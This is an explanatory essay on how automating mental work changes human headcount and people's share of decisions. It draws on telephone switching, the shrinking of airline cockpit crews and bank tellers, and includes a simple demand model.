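# Whether automating mental work draws people into decisions or pushes them out

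## How to count human involvement in a decision

Cognitive automation means using a machine to do perceiving, calculating, judging or choosing that a person used to do. Telephone switches, autopilots, credit-scoring software and AI coding agents are examples. Economists who study it mostly ask what happens to employment, but employment figures cannot show who makes the decisions afterwards. A bank that installs lending software may end up with more loan officers because cheaper loans attract more applicants, yet people may make a smaller share of its decisions because the software settles most applications without an officer opening the file.

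Distinguishing these results requires two measures. Headcount is the number of people employed in the occupation that used to do the automated task. The human share of decisions is the fraction of decisions of a given kind that a person makes or could realistically change. Headcount can be read fairly directly from a payroll or census. The human share is harder to observe because it depends on what somebody could have done at the time.

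### In, on and out of the loop

A machine can take over some stages of a decision and leave the rest to people. Crowston and Bolici's *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work* divides a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Most work decisions recur, and the result of each round is checked and becomes information for the next. This repeated cycle is the decision loop. A computer helpdesk that takes requests by email uses a system for the first and last stages, but a technician still works out the fault and picks the remedy. In credit-card fraud detection, there are too many transactions, arriving too fast, for a person to take part in the middle stages either.

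Engineers and lawyers loosely describe a person as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these positions by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can stop, modify or override them. Someone whose contribution is not required and who cannot intervene in the individual case is out of the loop. British law has a usable wording for this last position. Under the part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that covers the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

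How involved a person is depends on which decision one means. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing, and unable to intervene in the braking. Similarly, checking a mortgage applicant's income, scoring the risk, approving the loan and setting the rate are separate decisions, which different people or systems may make.

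Baum and Laux also count as "on the loop" a person who reviews the logs every week, or who sets the braking thresholds in advance and revises them later. Such a person shapes future decisions but cannot change the one under way. The human share of decisions leaves out this influence because it counts individual cases. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar position in draft guidance. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO does not regard designing or building a system as, in itself, meaningful involvement in the system's later decisions. The human share therefore omits the influence of a manager who sets a credit cut-off, even though that manager may have more power over who gets a loan than a hundred clerks reading files.

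A clerk who must click "approve" before anything happens, and who always clicks it, is harder to count. Under the causal test this clerk is a gate, but the clerk may have no realistic way to change the decision. Regulators have begun to define what a reviewer needs to be able to do so. The California Privacy Protection Agency's (CPPA) *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Under the California rules, a business that fails any of these conditions is letting the technology replace human decision-making. In Britain, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Companies' statements that "a human makes the final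 decision" are therefore weak evidence about the human share, and probably overstate it.

People also move between positions without changing jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing software, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switched off manual approval entirely in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (uninterrupted stretches of the agent's work) against 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving to watching. That is plausible, but the logs record only the moments when somebody stepped in. For the other 91 per cent of turns, they don't show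 whether the user was watching and content or had left the room. Estimates of the human share are therefore least certain for decisions that a person was nominally free to correct.

An economically central decision allocates substantial money, labour or risk, such as who gets credit, what price a seller sets or what a company builds. The legal category of a "significant decision" overlaps with this but is narrower in that it concerns effects on individuals. The British Act covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on the individual whose data the system processes, and the California rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Share trades or changes to an airline's fares may have no such effect on any identifiable person but still move a great deal of money in aggregate.

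### Tasks, jobs and new work

A job contains many tasks, which is a problem for forecasts of job losses because they often start from a list of things a machine can do. Crowston and Bolici point to the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which lists 16 tasks for a computer user support specialist. Software that answers users' questions takes over one of them. Somebody still has to notice the problem, collect the details, explain the diagnosis and carry out the fix. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* makes the same point about radiology, in which reading a scan is one task.

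This does not mean the job is safe. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, remarked that if machines do 90 per cent of a job, people will all do the remaining 10 per cent. The economist Joshua Gans examines this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, using the example of a lawyer freed from routine document review. The lawyer may spend the time on strategy, offer a better service at a lower price and attract more clients. Or there may be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers doing it. Gans objects to treating the job as a checklist and crossing out the tasks exposed to automation, because the surviving tasks change too. Firms regroup them, and some turn out to be bottlenecks whose quality limits the whole service. How many people remain depends partly on these changes and partly on demand.

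Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) supply the standard vocabulary in *Automation and New Tasks*. Displacement occurs when machines take over tasks that people did, and it always lowers labour's share of the value an industry produces. A productivity effect counteracts displacement, because cheaper production raises output, which increases demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken. Reinstatement is the arrival of new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming and database design after the spread of computers.

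Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35 per cent. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share rather than observing tasks directly. Where wages and capital costs could not explain a change, they counted falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement. Anything else that moved the labour share would also be counted, so the change between the periods is more informative than the exact figures.

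The estimates also measure payrolls, meaning wages multiplied by employment, and don't show who makes decisions. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention loan application analysts among the occupations in which computers created more specialised work. Measured reinstatement would be the same whether such an analyst made lending decisions or prepared files for software that made them.

### Why demand decides whether employment grows

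Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but mills did not shed workers, because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) builds a general argument on this history. In a competitive market, the price of a good equals the wage divided by output per worker, so the price halves when productivity doubles. The change in employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. The industry hires if the elasticity is above 1, because sales then grow faster than productivity, and lays people off if it is below 1.

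The elasticity of demand changes as people acquire more of a good. Somebody who owns one set of clothes has urgent uses for cheaper cloth, but few remain once they have full wardrobes and curtains. Bessen's rough estimates of elasticity fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Employment in all three industries rose for decades and then fell, while productivity climbed throughout. American mills weaving broad fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for part of the later decline.

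Three manufacturing industries are a narrow base for conclusions about lending or medicine, and Bessen concedes that demand for what AI produces may not follow a similar pattern. Bessen also limited the forecast to ten or twenty years, partly because markets saturate and partly because the argument applies only while people remain in production. Once a machine does the whole job, extra demand creates no work in that occupation. By 2010, according to Bessen, only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation.

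Bessen's rule assumes that labour is the only cost. Most decisions also need data, premises, equipment or capital, and a short calculation shows how much that matters. Set the original price of a decision, the number of decisions and the total human hours each at 1. Let labour make up a share s of the cost, and let automation remove a fraction a of the human hours per decision. The saving is sa, so the price falls to 1 − sa. With a price elasticity of ε, the number of decisions that customers buy rises to (1 − sa)^(−ε). Each now takes 1 − a of the old human time. Multiplying the two gives

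total human hours = (1 − a)(1 − sa)^(−ε)

The formula assumes that the machine costs nothing to run, that the firm passes all its savings on in lower prices, and that the elasticity stays constant. Wages and the working week also stay as they were, so that hours can stand in for headcount. Setting the total equal to 1 and solving for ε gives the break-even elasticity, at which extra demand exactly replaces the hours that automation removed:

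break-even elasticity = ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − sa)

If labour is the whole cost (s = 1), the break-even value is 1, as in Bessen's rule. The results below are for a service in which labour is 60 per cent of the cost and the elasticity is 2.5, which is within the range of Bessen's early estimates.

| Fraction of human hours removed (a) | Price | Number of decisions | Human hours per decision | Total human hours | Break-even elasticity |
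|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.44 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 6.97 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 9.88 | 0 | 0 | no finite value |

Automating half of the human work raises total hours by about 22 per cent. Automating nine-tenths of it cuts them by about 30 per cent, even though customers buy seven times as many decisions. Total hours peak when about 56 per cent of the work is automated and return to their starting level at about 81 per cent. This rise and fall resembles Bessen's, but the elasticity here is constant. Hours eventually fall because other costs keep the price at 0.40 or above, so demand can grow only about tenfold, while the human hours per decision can fall to zero.

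The rising half of that curve is sensitive to how much of the savings reaches buyers. If running the machine costs a tenth of the original price, then at a = 0.5 the price falls only to 0.80, and the 22 per cent gain becomes a loss of about 13 per cent. A free machine has the same effect if its owner keeps a third of the savings as profit. If the machine costs as much as the labour it replaces, the price does not change and human hours fall by the full fraction a, whatever the elasticity. Acemoglu and Restrepo call inventions that save little over the labour they replace "so-so technologies", citing automated customer service as an example, and consider them a greater threat to employment than brilliant ones.

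The formula gives hours of human work, which do not determine the human share of decisions. In the middle case, a = 0.5, a lender's officers might start by spending one hour on each of 1,000 applications. Software could then prepare every file so that an officer can decide it in half an hour, or it could decide half of the applications alone and leave officers a full hour for each of the others. Either way, applications rise to about 2,440 and the officers' total hours to about 1,220. Officers still decide every application if the software only prepares files, but they decide only half if it handles the rest alone. That half is about 1,220 applications, more than the 1,000 they decided before.

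## Telephone operators: a routing decision fully mechanized

In the early twentieth century, a local telephone call in a large American city usually needed two people to connect it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes the steps. When a light on the switchboard showed that a caller was waiting, an "A" operator answered and took the name of an exchange and a four-digit number. If the called line was within her reach, she plugged a cord into its socket herself. More often she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the connection. The "A" operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times an "A" operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000.

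Callers decided whom to ring, and operators decided how to route the calls. Routing left little room for judgement, but an operator could make mistakes or abuse the position. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, allegedly invented the mechanical switch in 1889 because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls.

Later versions of Strowger's system used a telephone with a rotary dial. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors until the selectors completed a circuit to the called line. For an ordinary local call, nobody at the exchange chose the route or had a chance to change it.

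Callers took over some of the operator's work, since they now had to enter the number correctly. Exchange names were an obstacle because a dial had only digits. AT&T, the company that dominated American telephony, solved this by printing letters beside the digits so callers could dial the exchange as a three-character prefix. Telephone companies used newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations to teach the public to dial, and some customers resented having to dial. The extra work for callers was only a few seconds per call.

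### Ninety years from invention to the last conversion

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. In 1917 its engineers began recommending mechanical switching for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 per cent. AT&T's first dial exchange opened in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of the company's total by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, converted in June 1978.

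Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly explains the delay, since the company could use investment in equipment to justify higher rates to its regulators. Mechanization took about as long in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991), where state postal organisations ran the telephones.

They attribute the slow start to poor early equipment and to the fact that switching affected almost everything else the company did. Removing the "A" operator meant finding another way to monitor calls, record them for billing and help callers in difficulty. Dial service also required new handsets, directories and numbering plans, retrained staff, sometimes new buildings, and regulators' approval for rate changes.

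Feigenbaum and Gross illustrate the obstacle with a model of a firm that carries out n activities. Each activity combines its own task with a shared task, switching. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2, and using the same kind of technology for both lowers it by a further β. A fully manual firm already saves β on each activity. If it automates only switching, it saves α/2 per activity but loses β, so its costs rise whenever β is greater than α/2, even if the machine is free. Automating everything saves α per activity and keeps β, but the firm must pay to automate all n + 1 tasks.

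Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate β for AT&T, so the model shows how interdependence could cause such a delay, but not how much of the delay it did cause. Their evidence comes from company records and from workforce changes in converted cities, where telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers after operators left. The poor performance of the early machines alone could explain much of the wait before 1917.

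The slow spread after 1919 is easier to explain. Machines saved the most money in the largest markets, because the cost of manual service rose faster than the number of subscribers. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which exceeds a billion at about 45,000 subscribers. As a city's network grew, operators had to reach more sockets and learn more exchange names, and calls went through more operators. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly converted, against 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of the smaller ones. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 inhabitants when it converted. The Depression and wartime limits on copper also caused shorter delays.

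### What happened to the operators

Because cities converted at different times, researchers can compare those that had lost their operators with similar ones that had not. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated the conversions from AT&T records and some 26,000 newspaper pages, and matched them to US censuses from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample contains 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 converted before the 1940 census. Cities of this size usually switched all at once, within a few minutes.

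They focused on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mostly hired from. The number of these women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after conversion and did not recover. The operating force as a whole shrank less, because the remaining work went largely to older and more experienced women. In their companion paper, Feigenbaum and Gross describe the drop among all female operators as nearly 50 per cent, although their log coefficient of −0.443 converts to about 36 per cent.

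Young women who reached working age after the conversion were about as likely to have a job as before. The number of operator jobs lost equalled 0.66 per cent of this group, but the share in work changed by only +0.03 percentage points (standard error 0.43; 95 per cent confidence interval roughly −0.8 to +0.9). Full replacement of the lost jobs fits the data best, but the interval also includes a fall of 0.66 points, which would mean that other work replaced none of them.

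Growth in other occupations makes it more plausible that new jobs replaced those lost at the switchboard. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.52. Women in their early twenties often found office jobs that paid about as much as operating a switchboard, but teenagers more often became waitresses, for less money. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as reinstatement. Replacement depended on the state of the economy, and young women's employment fell after conversion in the cities that the early Depression hit hardest.

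Women who were already operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, using family trees that genealogists had linked to census records to follow women whose surnames changed at marriage. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods. The estimates below compare operators whose city converted during the decade with operators whose city did not, after allowing for differences between the cities.

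| Outcome ten years later | All ages | Aged 26 or over at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | 8 to 9 points less likely | 12 to 14 points less likely |
| Working at all | about 4 points less likely | about 7 points less likely |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | about 10 points more likely | 6 to 9 points more likely |

The fall of 8 to 9 points cut operators' usual likelihood of staying in the job by about a third. Many women would have left within the decade anyway, since annual turnover reached 40 per cent. The estimates include women who had already quit when the machines arrived, so the effect on those the machines displaced was probably larger. A 1933 US Women's Bureau report covers 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries,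 which leaves 27 in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

High turnover also let AT&T shrink its workforce by not replacing people who left. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history website, reports that the company attributed most of the lost jobs to normal turnover and retirement, while unions accused it of deliberately creating "technological unemployment". Both descriptions fit the evidence, because much of the reduction came from hiring fewer young women, but older career operators also lost their jobs.

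### Whether more calls could have saved the job

Americans made about 5 billion telephone calls in 1902 and nearly 34 billion in 1937. The number of operators nationwide grew for much of this period, even as individual cities converted to mechanical switching.

| Census year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators on private switchboards | AT&T telephones on dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | none |
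| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | conversion just begun |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 32% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 60% |

The telephone industry employed twice as many operators in 1940 as in 1910. Over the same years, operators went from connecting all of AT&T's local calls to connecting about 40 per cent, assuming that dial and manual telephones carried equal traffic. ETHW puts peak employment even later, at more than 350,000 AT&T operators in the late 1940s. That figure may not be comparable with the census counts, but a late peak is plausible because the war had stopped new conversions. For about three decades after Norfolk, national headcount was therefore a poor guide to what happened in a city once its machines were running.

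Growth in calls supported employment only where exchanges were still manual. In a converted exchange, an ordinary local call took no operator time, so no increase in local calls could bring back the work. Other calls still needed an operator's help. If conversion removed 80 per cent of operator time per call on average, the top of AT&T's forecast, traffic would have had to grow fivefold to keep the same number of operators, but it grew by 54 per cent between 1917 and 1937.

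Telephone companies typically raised their rates after a conversion, citing the cost of the equipment, so automation also did not stimulate demand by making calls cheaper. Growth in calls was instead a reason to automate, because more calls made it harder to have an operator handle each one. In 1930 an AT&T official warned that if the company kept growing at the same rate, it would need most of the young women in American cities as operators within a few years.

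Some calls still needed an operator after conversion. Specialised operators set up long-distance calls that required a chain of connections between exchanges. Callers who did not know a number or needed emergency help had to explain what they wanted, and a dial could transmit only digits. Subscribers who still had manual telephones also needed operators. This work required more experience than local switching, so the occupation aged. Young, white, American-born women fell from 72 per cent of the telephone industry's operators in 1910 to 28 per cent in 1940.

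Private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and large firms also employed more operators, as the table shows, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that conversion to dial moved young women into those jobs. At the telephone companies, later machines took over more of the remaining calls until, according to ETHW, only long-distance and collect calls needed an operator. The person who answers a collect call pays for it, so the operator had to ask whether they would accept the charge.

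## Airline cockpits: fewer people per flight, more pilots overall

Mechanical telephone exchanges handled ordinary local calls entirely, whereas in airliners machines took over parts of several jobs and the pilots absorbed the rest. A long-haul crew of the 1950s could include two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Airlines dropped the radio operator and navigator in the 1960s and the flight engineer about two decades later, according to a conference talk by Airbus training executive Joe Houghton, reported in *Going It Alone* (Werfelman, 2018).

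The radio operator exchanged messages in Morse code and judged which frequency would carry them. Reliable long-range voice radio let the pilots speak to controllers themselves. The navigator estimated the aircraft's position from star sightings, radio bearings, speed and elapsed time. Doppler radar and then inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured accelerations, automated this estimate, but the pilots still decided whether to change course.

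Flight engineers began as airborne mechanics. Pan American put mechanics on its aircraft in 1933 because remote Latin American airfields could not make repairs, according to the historian Nick Komons in FAA's *World* (1981), the staff magazine of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Later engineers judged whether the engines and other systems were working properly and adjusted them in flight. On the Lockheed Constellation of 1946, the engineer handled 395 of the 629 cockpit items that needed attention. Automatic carburettors and better engine gauges removed some of this work. By 1980 Boeing was designing aircraft whose computers would run and monitor the systems and report faults on screens.

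Regulators and union contracts also influenced the size of cockpit crews. From 1931 the US government required a copilot on larger scheduled aircraft. In 1948 it required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners above 80,000 pounds, although weight is a poor guide to a crew's workload. The Douglas DC-6 had no engineer's station, so its extra crew member sat in a jump seat, out of reach of the controls, and served as a lookout. When jets arrived, American Airlines and others avoided pilots' strikes by adding a third pilot alongside the flight engineer. This fourth person, nicknamed the "featherbird", drew full pay but had no meaningful duties. The change raised the crew from three to four without changing the human share of decisions.

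### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new twin-engine jet, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected. Boeing was also developing the 757 and 767 for two pilots, but some airlines had already accepted union demands for a third crew member. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, Eastern Air Lines, the 757's launch customer, agreed to keep the third seat, and United flew its Boeing 737s with three people in the cockpit until 1981. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force and gave it 120 days to decide whether two-pilot crews were safe.

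McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) set out the cases for and against a third crew member in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. ALPA argued that a third person relieved the pilots when work suddenly piled up, watched for other aircraft and could help if a pilot fell ill. It also doubted that automated systems were as reliable as their makers claimed. The manufacturers and airlines answered that automation had reduced the workload, that a third person with too little to do would become bored and distract the pilots, and that the engineer's seat gave a poor view outside. Pilots used to crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to crews of two tended to see no difference.

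The task force could compare actual records because two-pilot jets had been flying in the United States since the mid-1960s. It compiled data on 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of these, which the task force called crew-related.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
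|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. Two-person crews had a slightly lower rate of crew-related accidents per departure but a clearly higher rate per hour. Their flights were about half as long, and most accidents happen near airports, so McLucas and colleagues gave more weight to the per-departure rate. They also read the files on all 74 crew-related accidents, but the accident investigators had never considered whether crew size played a part.

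Some of the other evidence favoured the union. Two-person crews voluntarily reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews did. In 37 per cent of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to evade, the third person saw the other aircraft first. But three-person crews reported about 25 near-collisions per million departures, against 15 for two-person crews. A higher rate of voluntary reports could mean that crews had more incidents or that they were more willing to report them.

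McLucas and colleagues concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable and that safety did not justify a third crew member on the DC-9-80. They were more cautious about the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, saying that two pilots could "potentially" fly them safely if the aircraft passed certification. Because accidents are rare, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. But two-pilot jets had made more than 19 million departures, and the union could not show that a third person had prevented accidents.

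The task force advised the FAA to add working airline pilots to its certification teams, improve how test pilots rated their workload, and test combinations of equipment failures. It did not certify the Boeing 757 and 767 itself, but its main effect on them was to remove the official safety argument for a third crew member. ALPA's leaders accepted this result. Boeing could keep the two-pilot cockpit that the two aircraft shared, and pilots could fly both on a common rating.

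### How much growth it takes to replace a seat

If pilots' working hours stay the same, the number of cockpit jobs depends on total flying hours multiplied by crew size. To keep the same number of jobs, flying hours must grow by 150 per cent when crews shrink from five people to two, and by 50 per cent when they shrink from three to two.

American airlines needed less growth than that after 1980 because two-person crews already flew 42 per cent of scheduled passenger departures that year. The average departure had 2.58 people in the cockpit. Three-person flights lasted about twice as long as two-person flights, so the average weighted by flying time was about 2.7. Moving every flight to two people would therefore remove about 27 per cent of cockpit jobs, and flying would have to grow by about 37 per cent to restore those jobs.

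The FAA expected airline take-offs and landings to grow by only 21 per cent between 1980 and 1992. If the whole fleet had switched to two-person crews by then and average flight length had stayed the same, about a tenth of cockpit jobs would have disappeared. The switch was slower because airlines kept flying their three-person aircraft for years. Since 1980 American airlines have expanded by far more than the 37 per cent needed to offset smaller crews, so the number of cockpit jobs very probably rose. This is an inference from traffic rather than a count of pilots, and changes in annual hours per pilot would alter it.

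The loss fell hardest on flight engineers who had trained as mechanics. Airliners had two pilots before and after the change, so growth in flying added jobs for captains and copilots, but these engineers had no path into those jobs. Delta had foreseen the problem in the 1940s and filled the engineer's seat with pilots, who could move up to copilot and then captain.

Better aircraft also threatened pilots' jobs. A Boeing 707 could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s with no more pilots in the cockpit, and pilots feared that demand would not grow fast enough to make up for this, according to FAA historian Komons. Aircraft size has mattered even more over the long run. In 1930 one airline executive complained that airlines could not afford a copilot with about seven occupied seats per trip. In 2019 airlines carried 4.8 billion passengers on 38 million flights, or about 126 per flight, according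 to the international figures in ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024). Pilot employment therefore grows with the number and length of flights, and more slowly than passenger numbers.

### The proposal to leave one pilot alone

Manufacturers have proposed two further reductions. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations, one pilot would handle the whole flight. Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of extended minimum-crew operations, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. EASA currently requires two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

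Long flights are the main commercial target. They already carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. If a flight with three pilots needed only two, the airline could use a third fewer pilots on that route. Houghton described a more radical arrangement, with first officers working from a control centre on the ground and each monitoring six to ten flights. That is 1.1 to 1.17 people per flight, before counting spare staff for emergencies. Flying would have to grow by roughly 70 to 80 per cent for the number of jobs to stay the same.

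Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the cruise proposal in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for EASA. Their project included a survey of pilots and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators, in which one pilot was alone for up to two and a half hours. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep, and pilots reported boredom throughout. Workload stayed comfortable as long as nothing went wrong.

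Results in emergencies were mixed. Crews handled an engine fire as well after a shortened solo period as in normal flight. However, the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test a pilot facing it alone. In the other experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Some pilots also had a high workload during a complex system failure. The A320 experiment had few participants, so it is better for finding problems than for measuring how often they would occur.

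Rutten and colleagues could not demonstrate equivalent safety. They also saw little financial benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, which they did not expect to happen. Manufacturers had not disclosed details of the systems they planned to install, so the safety finding applies mainly to today's cockpits and does not show that a redesigned one would be unsafe.

EASA accepted the conclusion and redirected its rulemaking towards "smart cockpit" equipment for two-pilot flights, including systems that monitor whether a pilot is alert. It also postponed its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Mexico Business News, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) concerns smaller crews. But the agency is still preparing for more automation. In a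 June 2026 paper on AI, quoted by Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it anticipated operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). These are not airliners, but the decision does not suggest that the FAA plans to reduce crews soon.

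### Why the second pilot is harder to replace

After the flight engineer left, two people could still fly the aircraft. Removing one of them leaves nobody to take over immediately if the other collapses. Rutten and colleagues cite an older simulation study in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a fellow pilot's subtle incapacitation. They found no instrument that could detect every form of it. Software that monitors for odd control inputs would often detect the problem late, since a pilot may have little to do for long stretches of the cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but many cargo flights have none, and Houghton expected single-pilot flying to begin with cargo.

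A sleeping pilot is also a poor substitute for one in the next seat. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on an oxygen mask, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up first. Healthy pilots also go to the toilet about every two hours, and the planned solo period is longer than that.

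ALPA's case rests on such situations. The union cites observations of airline operations in which pilots managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, and estimates that 99.9994 per cent of malfunctions do not lead to an accident. These figures show that crews of two cope very well, but include no comparison with a pilot flying alone. The union has an interest in keeping the jobs, and in 1981 it used similar arguments about workload and incapacitation for keeping the third seat. This time, however, independent researchers reached the same conclusion about today's cockpits.

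Pilot fatigue can support either side of the argument. More than three-quarters of some 7,200 European pilots in a union survey reported "microsleeps" (Daleo, 2026, *Survey*). Manufacturers can reasonably argue that planned sleep would be better than accidental sleep. But microsleeps also make it more dangerous to rely on one person staying awake.

The 1981 task force could examine years of two-pilot jet flights, but airlines cannot build a comparable record with one pilot to support certification while the rules require two. EASA plans to collect experience with new equipment in two-pilot cockpits first. Those flights can show whether an alertness monitor works, but not how well a pilot makes decisions after two hours alone.

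Passengers may also refuse to fly with one pilot. Houghton considered public attitudes decisive and expected people to adjust gradually, as they had to ride-hailing and virtual assistants. Unions are trying to prevent that adjustment. In its campaign *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. Neither position establishes whether passengers would accept a single pilot for a cheaper ticket.

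A minimum-crew rule protects the number of pilots better than it protects their share of the decisions, because automation could take over more of the urgent decisions without removing anyone from the cockpit. During the cruise, the autopilot holds the aircraft's course while the pilots watch, so they are on the loop for those corrections. They are in the loop when they choose an airport for a diversion. Rutten and colleagues assume that aircraft approved for solo cruising would automatically avoid collisions and begin an emergency descent after losing cabin pressure, leaving the pilot to check that they did so correctly. Regulators could allow the same functions on a flight with two pilots. ALPA rejects the idea that computers already do most of the flying, but it also notes that no safety reporting system records how often pilots correct the automation.

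## Bank tellers: growth alongside cash machines, decline with mobile banking

No rule requires banks to keep tellers the way regulators require airlines to keep two pilots in the cockpit. Even so, the number of tellers in the United States held up for decades while banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines, which did the tellers' most common task. The number fell by about two-fifths after 2010, when more and more customers stopped coming to branches.

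A teller handling a withdrawal checks who the customer is, makes sure the account holds enough money, counts out the notes and records the transaction. A cash machine does the same job, identifying the customer by an account number on a magnetic stripe and a PIN, and checking the balance with the bank's computer. Chemical Bank was the first American bank to install one, on Long Island in 1969, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Customers were slow to trust the machines. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, cites a 1977 newspaper report from a Citibank branch in Queens, where most people preferred to queue for a teller. Americans made fewer than 10 million cash-machine transactions in 1975, 3.5 billion in 1985 and 10 billion in 1995, according to *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig, 1997), published by the Federal Reserve Bank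 of Cleveland.

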